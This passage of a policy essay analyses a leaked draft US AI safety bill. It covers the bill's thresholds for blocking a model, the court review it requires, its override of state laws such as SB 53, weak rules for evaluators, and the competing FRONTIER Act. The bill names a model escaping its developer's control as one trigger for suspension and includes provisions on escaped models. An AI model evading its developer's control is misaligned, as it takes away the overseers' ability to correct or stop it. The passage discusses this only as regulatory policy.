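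Six weeks before the essay, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill was more cautious about government power than the essay. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court.

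The figures match those in California's law, which uses them to define the risks a company must manage, whereas here they limit what the government may stop. TechSpot mocks the cut-off because a model that threatened 49 people would fall below it. The word "imminent" is a more serious problem. In the earlier illustration, Wren raised the expected rate of successful biological attacks from one every 50 years to one every ten. That is a terrible result, but Commerce could not have shown on any particular day that an attack was about to happen.

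*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes further obstacles. The court would owe no deference to Commerce or to the independent evaluators. It would have to consider how a blocking order would hurt the developer, users and the public. But Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the bill doesn't require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. Calvin also thinks the bill would probably make such an order harder to get than under existing law, because the bill would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

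The bill would override SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Anthropic's June policy framework had proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies to prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

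There is a reasonable case for some of this caution. Commerce had withdrawn two of Anthropic's models in June under rules that were not public, and a court hearing would have forced officials to explain themselves. Hashim accepts that the experience probably shaped the bill, and praises its provisions on security, escaped models and automated research. But a process strict enough to stop an arbitrary official may also delay a justified order until it is too late. In his November essay, Amodei seems to seek a middle course, with a "well-defined administrative process" instead of a petition to a judge. Anthropic has also told lawmakers that it will rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state laws.

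Critics of the draft prefer *The FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would have licensed outside bodies assess whether the largest developers' frameworks, governance and safeguards are adequate, which no state law requires. An assessor could tell Northlake that "determined people fail" is too loose a standard, whereas California can only ask whether Northlake met it. However, the act would override the same state laws, so a lot would depend on how well the licensing worked.

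Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto whatever Democrats passed, and that they were unlikely to have the votes to override a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful and thought some Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing and might now cooperate.
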